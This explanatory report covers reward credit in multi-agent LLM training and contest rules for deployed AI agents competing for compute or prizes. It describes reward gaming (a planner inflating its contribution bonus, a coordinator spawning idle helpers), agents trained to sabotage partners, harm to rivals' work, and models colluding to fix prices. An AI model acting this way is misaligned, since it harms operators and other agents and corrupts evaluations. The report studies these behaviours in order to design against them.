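Two agents trained with ReMA did worse than a single trained agent, but with the remedy they did better than the single agent. The remedy also made training more stable. ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after 150 training steps, but did not collapse with the remedy.

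All three parts of the remedy seem to help. On a set of olympiad problems, the 7B model solved 52.3% with the full remedy, 47.9% with the division put back, 45.3% without the influence bonus and 50.6% without restarts. But none of these versions removes only the division, so we can't tell how much of the laziness the division caused. Zhang and colleagues say that removing it helps but doesn't completely solve the problem.

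The influence bonus can reward a misleading message as much as a helpful one, because both can influence the next message equally. Only the reward for the final answer distinguishes between them. A survey by Zhang describes a similar risk with bonuses for working in parallel, where a coordinating agent collects the bonus by starting helpers that do nothing useful. Rewarding agents for signs of teamwork can therefore replace idleness with pointless activity.

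### When less noise helps

Contribution signals also address the noise in shared reward. Ben-Gal and Tong tested whether reducing this noise improves learning. Their agents were copies of Llama-3.2-3B, each with its own role instructions and small set of trainable weights. The agents answered school maths problems, and a router picked the one answer that earned a reward. Before training, the agents solved 51% to 61% of the problems.

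Ben-Gal and Tong first measured each signal's noise relative to shared reward. An agent's exact contribution, which requires grading every answer, had 0.37 times the noise of shared reward. But in real training, the developer sees only the grade of the picked answer and has to estimate the rest. The standard estimate had 1.9 times the noise of shared reward early in training and 15.4 times later, because it divides by the router's picking probabilities, which shrink as the router becomes confident. A hybrid signal that avoids this division had 0.73 times the noise of shared reward.

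With three agents, the less noisy hybrid signal did not improve training. Over seven runs of 500 updates each, average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with shared reward, 3.3 with the hybrid signal and 3.4 with the standard estimate. These differences are too small to show which signal works best. Ben-Gal and Tong had recorded four predictions before this training, and all four were wrong. They point out that with three agents, shared reward is only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid signal.

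Shared reward gets noisier as the team grows, so a repeat of the test used nine agents. Each team had three untrained agents in one role and three identical copies in each of two other roles. The copies in a role saw the same problems and the same rewards, but one learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from a contribution signal. Because the copies were on the same team, differences in luck between teams don't affect the comparison. In the table, gains are changes in accuracy in percentage points, and a copy counts as collapsed if it ends more than five points below the untrained agent.

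| Size of training steps | Gain: shared | Gain: winner-take-all | Gain: contribution | Collapsed: shared | Collapsed: winner-take-all | Collapsed: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 8 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
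| 16 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The main test used the three smallest step sizes. Copies trained with the contribution signal beat those trained with shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.000075). The contribution signal also tolerated larger steps. At step size 4, 4 of 10 copies trained with shared reward collapsed, while none trained with the contribution signal did. With each signal at its own best step size, the contribution signal gained 5.5 points more, though the uncertainty range is 0.1 to 20 points.

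Winner-take-all also did better on average than shared reward at every step size, and the contribution signal's lead over winner-take-all (21 of 30 comparisons) could be due to chance. The router in the nine-agent test chose at random, which removed the bias of winner-take-all, so all three signals had the same average update. The test therefore compared the effects of noise, not rivalry, and is not evidence that competition between agents is harmless.

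Ben-Gal and Tong looked for the bias in three-agent teams with a router that rated the answers, but they could not distinguish it from chance. Their clearest evidence comes from eight small routed systems in which they could calculate the correct update exactly. In all eight, winner-take-all rewards led to lower final joint performance than shared rewards. In the same systems, when two signals were both unbiased, agents learned faster from the less noisy one in 36 of 40 pairs.

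The nine-agent test also measured how well each copy answered problems by itself. It shows that agents learn faster from a less noisy reward signal, but not that a whole team trained with contribution-based rewards works better together.

### Rewarding what an agent adds

Two other studies trained agents that build on each other's work. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (CCPO), a Thinker writes notes on a maths problem and a Solver reads them and gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the score with its notes minus the score when the Solver answers alone. Nobody can answer without the Solver, so the Solver's reward combines the joint score with its score alone. The table compares CCPO with shared reward on two maths tests.

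| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

On MATH500, which resembles the training problems, CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher for every model. Across all five tests, it was better in 13 of 18 cases and worse in the other five. With another training algorithm, it was better in four of ten cases and worse in three. Each result comes from a single training run, and AMC23 has only 40 problems, so a gap of ten points equals four answers. CCPO also requires extra computation because the Solver must answer again without the notes.

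After CCPO training, removing the Thinker lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models tested, so the Solver was using the Thinker's notes. But without the same test for agents trained on shared reward, we can't say that CCPO made the Thinker less idle than shared reward did.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses a planner that assigns parts of a question to workers that search for information. One model, Qwen3-8B, plays all the roles. The training method, SHARP, adds up a shared reward for a correct final answer, a reward for each agent's contribution and a reward for using tools correctly. SHARP is named after Shapley values, but it calculates a worker's credit as a difference reward.

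SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering tests, about 6% higher than the 30.81 averaged by MATPO, the best of the systems trained without contribution credit. The paper's headline gain of 14.05% over multi-agent systems is larger because it also includes weaker baselines. On one test, accuracy was 47.0% without contribution credit, 47.6% when only the planner received it, 48.0% when only the workers did and 50.8% when both did.

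The planner's credit depends on the workers' average contribution, with negative contributions counted as zero, so the planner can earn a bonus without improving the answer. Suppose it can answer a question correctly on its own. If it does, the workers contribute nothing and it gets no bonus. If it instead relies on a worker for an essential fact, that worker's contribution is 1 and the planner gets a bonus. This is another case of an agent that can change its own baseline. The study doesn't show that planners learned to do this, and the shared reward would discourage it whenever it led to wrong answers.

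### Whether the agents could harm each other

Most of these experiments gave the agents no opportunity for sabotage or no reward for it.

| Experiment | Could an agent spoil another's work? | Could it raise its reward that way? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages for an audience | No | – |
| Search rankings | No | – |
| Adversarial partners in cooperative games | Yes, by blocking or refusing to cooperate | Yes, without added safeguards |
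| Planning and reasoning agents | Yes, with misleading messages | No |
| Maths answers with a router | No | – |
| Thinker and Solver | Yes, with misleading notes | No |
| Planner and workers | Yes, with misleading results | Not by spoiling the final answer |

In the experiments with adversarial partners, the agents had both an opportunity to sabotage and a reward for it, and they learned to do it. However, the researchers rewarded these agents directly for their partner's failure, not for winning a prize. The result therefore shows that training can teach sabotage, but not how often agents would learn it when competing for selection.

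SHARP recorded harm between agents. The share of calls to workers that turned a correct answer into a wrong one fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share that helped rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. The harmful calls were presumably mistakes, since a worker lost credit for them. Under winner-take-all rewards, the same act could have benefited the worker, but none of these studies trained agents that could damage a rival's work while competing to have their own selected.

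## Contest rules for deployed agents that must compete

In training, a developer can avoid most contests by scoring each agent separately. After deployment, some prizes stay scarce whatever the designer does, such as a computing budget, a place in a product, a customer or the top of a leaderboard. But the designer still chooses how many prizes there are, who judges, how much luck affects the outcome and what the contestants can see.

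### Paying for a fixed standard

The most direct remedy is to reward every agent that reaches a fixed level of performance, such as a program that passes all its tests. An agent then gains nothing from a rival's failure. This works fully only if the designer can reward every agent that passes. If four agents pass but the product has room for only one, they still have to compete for that place.

A fixed standard can also help when there is only one prize. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a 2005 model by Kong-Pin Chen in which a firm hires an outsider if none of its own employees does well enough. Harder work improves an employee's chances against both colleagues and outsiders, but sabotage works only against colleagues.

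For software agents, the outsider could be an existing program that none of them can tamper with. Suppose B has a 50% chance of beating A and, independently, a 40% chance of beating the existing program, so it beats both and wins 20% of the time. If B improves its own work and adds ten points to both chances, it wins 30% of the time. If B instead sabotages A's work and adds ten points to the first chance only, it wins 24% of the time. Without the existing program, either act would have raised B's chance of winning by the same ten points.

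The drawbacks are that the designer has to measure performance, not just rank it, and may end up with no new program. The support for this rule is theoretical.

### More than one prize

In an earlier example, C had a 20% chance of beating A and a 60% chance of beating B, and had to beat both to win. Spoiling A's work raised C's chance of winning by 6 percentage points, and spoiling B's raised it by 2. If the best two of the three get equal prizes instead, C only has to avoid coming last, and its chance of a prize is 68%. Spoiling A's work raises this to 72% and spoiling B's raises it to 76%, so C now gains more by sabotaging B, the weaker rival.

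Huang and colleagues work out when this helps a designer find the strongest of three contestants. If the drop in reward from second place to last is large enough, each contestant sabotages only the weaker of its two opponents. The weakest is then sabotaged by both of the others, the middle one only by the weakest, and the strongest by nobody. The proof requires particular distributions of luck and high enough costs of effort and sabotage.

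This rule redirects sabotage without stopping it, and the designer has to provide a second prize. It also has little experimental support. *How Many Winners Are Good to Have?* reports an experiment in which a balanced mix of winners and losers seemed to raise productive effort, although the underlying model had predicted no effect. But sabotage damaged all opponents at once, so the experiment couldn't show whether a second prize protects the most able competitors.

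### Leaving part of the choice to chance

In Tullock's model, total spending falls when the contest becomes less decisive. A designer can make a contest less decisive by picking the winner by lottery, with better odds for better entries or equal odds for every entry above a threshold.

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, compared ordinary competitions for research grants with lotteries among qualifying proposals. In their model, scientists spend time on proposals that they could have spent on research, and a strong proposal takes less work if the idea is good. They found that the waste per grant depends on how many proposals qualify for the draw, not on how many win. Suppose 45% of proposals qualify and 15% get funded. Each qualifier has a one-in-three chance, so applicants expect a third of the benefit they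 would get from qualifying if every qualifier were funded, and they put in a third of the effort. Per grant, this is as efficient as an ordinary competition that funds 45%.

A plain draw is less wasteful than a full competition, but the projects it funds are of lower average quality. A draw with several tiers, in which the best proposals have three times the odds of the weakest qualifiers, falls between the two in both quality and waste.

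Gross and Bergstrom knew of no data comparing the two systems, but they mention an Australian funder that halved the length of its application form. Researchers then spent more time on their applications, which fits the prediction that effort depends on the prize and the odds of winning, not on the length of the form.

A German foundation for higher education has since tried a lottery at the start of the process. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) report in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* that the foundation received 6,033 short expressions of interest in 2024. It drew 500 applicants at random, invited full proposals from them and funded 152 after peer review. They estimate that the process cost €4.19 million in working time, and that peer review of full proposals from everyone willing to write one would have cost €13.13 million.

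The second figure comes from a simulation based on applicants' own reports of their hours and whether they would have applied. The saving comes from fewer people writing full proposals, not from each person competing less hard. Applicants split almost evenly over which system they preferred, but only about a quarter thought the lottery was better for the quality of funded projects. The reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected.

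Lotteries also need a limit on entries per owner, because a software agent that can enter ten copies of itself gets ten tickets.

### Opponents who are not rivals

Designers often have to make agents interact to evaluate them, as when the agents negotiate or play a game. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers tournaments in which people submit strategies for games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Usually, every strategy plays every other and the organizer ranks them by total points.

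Suppose a player occasionally gets the chance to remove 100 points from its opponent's score, secretly and without gaining or losing any points itself. A player that cares only about its own points has no reason to do it, but one that cares about its rank should even give up a few points for the chance.

Paying each participant in proportion to points would solve this, but Oesterheld considers it impractical. It would reward people just for entering, an entry fee might bring the tournament under gambling law, and organizers can't control how much prestige goes to the top-ranked strategy.

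His solution is to split the participants at random into groups A and B. Each strategy in A plays every strategy in B and none in A. The organizer then ranks the strategies in A against one another, and does the same for B. An agent in A that takes 100 points from an opponent changes only the ranking of group B, so it gains nothing. (This assumes that each match is separate. If an agent could cripple an opponent that its own rivals had yet to play, their results would change too.)

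Splitting the participants into two groups gives less information about each strategy. With 40 participants, the usual format tests each strategy against 39 opponents. Oesterheld says the split reduces this to 19, though two equal groups would give 20. If opponents vary at random, the error in a strategy's average score grows by about 40%. This matters less in a large tournament, but spite is usually weaker there too.

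Oesterheld also worries that outsiders will merge the two rankings. If the organizer publishes the strategies, anyone can run the usual tournament and announce a single winner. If the organizer publishes only the scores, people may treat the highest scorer across both groups as the real winner. That comparison is unfair in a small tournament because the two groups faced different opponents, but it becomes more valid as the groups grow. If a high place in the merged ranking brings prestige, participants again have a reason for spite.

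The organizer could publish only how far each score falls below the top score in its group. But if both groups contain nearly identical strategies, such as one that never cooperates, a careful reader can use those strategies to work out the original scores. Publishing only ranks would prevent this, but it would hide how close the runner-up came and might encourage riskier strategies.

The split also produces two winners. A designer with a single prize could toss a coin between them, but would pass over the better one half the time. A final between them would make them rivals again. Nobody seems to have tested the design on real participants. The argument for it is simple, so the greater uncertainty is about its drawbacks.

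### The same split in peer review

Many reviewers at scientific conferences have papers of their own under review, and they can improve those papers' chances by marking down competing ones. The usual remedy is to divide the authors into groups, have each group review another group's papers, and decide which papers to accept from each group separately.

*Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues, 2022) used data from a 2018 machine-learning conference to measure how much expertise is lost when the best reviewer for a paper may be in the wrong group. A random split into two groups lost 16.8% of the total match between reviewers and papers. A carefully chosen split lost 11.7%, and removing 53 reviewers who had each written more than three papers reduced that loss to 8.9%. Those reviewers had tied many papers together, because everyone linked by a shared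 paper has to go into the same group.

More groups can reduce the loss of expertise. Dhull and colleagues prove that seven groups are enough to avoid it entirely if each reviewer has written exactly one paper and each paper gets three reviews. But the conference would then have to make seven separate selections, each less reliable because it draws from a smaller pool.

No method removes the conflict completely. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) proves that, under mild assumptions about who wrote what, a conference that prevents reviewers from influencing the fate of their own papers can't always follow the reviewers when they agree on which of two papers is better.

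The split also doesn't stop participants from trading favours. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) describes reviewers who advertise for partners on WhatsApp, Telegram and X. Each partner asks the conference to assign them the other's paper, and whoever gets it returns a high score. Two partners in different groups can still do this. Agents in a split tournament could trade points across groups in the same way, so the organizer would have to watch for deals as well as attacks.

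### Judges, barriers and penalties

A judge with no stake in the result gains nothing by giving false marks. When the prize was large, the vegetable packers did much better work if an expert chose the winner than if their rivals did. But the designer has to pay for such a judge, and a neutral judge can still do harm, as in the debates where a fair judge's comments made the models less accurate.

Keeping agents apart can prevent them from directly damaging each other's work, which a judge can't do. For software, this means giving each agent its own copy of the files and no access to the others' copies. This is probably the easiest protection when the agents don't need to work together. When they do, it also prevents them from helping one another.

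Penalties are for the cases that remain. Often the heaviest penalty available is to take away the prize, which can be too weak to deter sabotage. Suppose sabotage raises an agent's chance of winning from 30% to 50%, and the designer catches one saboteur in four. A saboteur then wins and keeps the prize 37.5% of the time, which is still better than the 30% it would get without sabotage. The designer would have to catch more than 40% of saboteurs to make sabotage the worse choice.

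Chowdhury and Gürtler report that Curry and Mongrain (2009), using a similar model, found that giving a confiscated prize to another contestant helps deter cheating. Honest agents can then inherit a prize, and an agent that cheats risks losing that chance. But this also gives the runner-up a reason to get the winner disqualified, by provoking it or planting evidence. When the offence is ranking one's peers dishonestly, the evidence is in the rankings themselves, and *Catch Me if I Can*, by Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, presents methods for detecting it there.

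The best field evidence on penalties is from judo, where fighters committed more offences after the first one was no longer penalised. Contestants can also punish one another. In laboratory contests, the threat of retaliation deterred sabotage, but other experiments showed that retaliation can provoke more retaliation until everyone is worse off.

Agents might instead agree on penalties in advance. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six language models in four games where each player gains by not cooperating. Without any added mechanism, the models failed to cooperate throughout. The mechanisms that worked best were contracts, in which players agree on payments that depend on what each does, and mediators, to whom players can hand over their decision. A contract between contestants might require anyone who damages another's files to pay the owner. However, the games were not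 contests for a prize. Agents that can make contracts can also agree to fix prices, as several did in the vending-machine simulations.

### Hiding who is ahead

Agents can't target the leader for sabotage if they don't know who is leading. Gürtler and colleagues showed that concealing interim results restores the incentive to work hard early on, and their experiment supported this. Chowdhury and Gürtler consider restricting information perhaps the most important policy against sabotage.

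Other evidence is less favourable. *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* found none of the predicted effects of known standings among professional teams, including sabotage by the leaders. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when the same agents compete every week, because past winners are likely to win again. Occasionally adding unknown contestants would help.

In Stäbler's experiment, hiding the number of contestants raised total performance whenever a player had at least a 6% chance of being the only one to enter, but made no difference when the chance was 0.4%. The gain came from players who worked hard against rivals who weren't there, so hiding the number would not help with four agents that are all certain to compete. Stäbler also found more sabotage than predicted in groups of three to five, so he doubts that adding contestants is a good remedy.

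Hiding information can conflict with rules that rely on retaliation, since contestants can only retaliate if they know who attacked them. The designer can partly avoid this by revealing who committed sabotage but not who is ahead.

### Four agents bidding for next week's compute

Suppose a company has one block of computing time to give away next week, and four of its agents want it. Each prepares a bid using some of this week's computing time, which it can't get back, and the bids are of no other use. The following figures are all assumptions:

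- The block is worth 100 units to A's project, 80 to B's, and 20 each to C's and D's.
- Each agent tries to maximize the value it gets minus what it spends.
- The agents know these values, but the company does not.
- Under the threshold rule, a bid that meets the standard costs any agent 7 units.

The next table gives results calculated from these assumptions, with each agent playing its Nash equilibrium strategy. "Left over" is the value of the chosen project minus all spending. The last column shows how much B would gain on average if it could remove A from the contest before the bidding and everyone knew A was out.

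| Rule | Total spending | Value of chosen project | Left over | B's gain from removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all: highest bid wins | 72 | 92 | 20 | 60 |
| Lottery weighted by spending (r = 1) | 44 | 91 | 47 | 33 |
| Threshold, then an even draw | 14 | 90 | 76 | 0 |
| Even draw among all four | 0 | 55 | 55 | 7 |

C and D stay out under both winner-take-all, where A wins 60% of the time, and the weighted lottery, where A wins 56% of the time. Under the threshold rule, A and B each spend 7 units for an even chance of winning. C stays out because a one-in-three chance of 20 units is worth only 6.7. Winner-take-all selects a project worth 2 units more than the threshold rule does, but uses 58 more units to find it.

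The threshold also removes B's reason to attack A before the deadline, because C or D would then qualify in A's place and B would still have an even chance. This protection ends at the deadline, because nobody can replace A after that. Deleting A's bid would then be worth 40 to B under the threshold rule, 37 under winner-take-all and 44 under the weighted lottery. The company should lock bids once they are submitted, whichever rule it uses.

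The threshold's advantage depends on setting the standard well. If meeting it took only 4 units, all four agents would qualify. They would spend 16 in total and the average project would be worth 55, leaving 39, less than a draw with no standard would leave. If it took 35, A and B would spend 70 between them and leave 20, no better than winner-take-all. The company doesn't know what the block is worth to each agent, so it would probably have to find the right level by trial and error.

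The ranking of the rules also depends on how much the projects differ in value. If all four were worth 100, an even draw would choose as well as any contest and waste nothing. Computing time can also be divided among the projects. If a quarter of the block is worth a quarter as much to each project, an equal split guarantees the 55 that the even draw gives on average.

### The rules side by side

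| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward everyone who meets a fixed standard | Gains from a rival's failure | Measuring performance; a prize for everyone who passes | Theory |
| Prizes for all but the last | Sabotage of the ablest | Extra prizes; sabotage of the weakest | Theory |
| Weighted lottery | Part of the overspending | Sometimes a weaker winner; limits on copies | Theory |
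| Threshold and draw | Spending beyond the standard | Finding the right standard; no choice among qualifiers | Theory |
| Split pool | Gains from harming an opponent | About half the opponents; two winners | A simple argument; costs measured in peer review |
| Outside judge | False marks from rivals | The judge's time and mistakes | Laboratory and field experiments |
| Separate workspaces | Direct damage to rivals' work | Help between agents | Theory |
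| Penalties | Sabotage that is likely to be detected | Monitoring; false accusations | Theory; judo records |
| Hidden standings | Attacks on the leader; holding back early | Keeping results secret | One experiment for, one natural experiment against |
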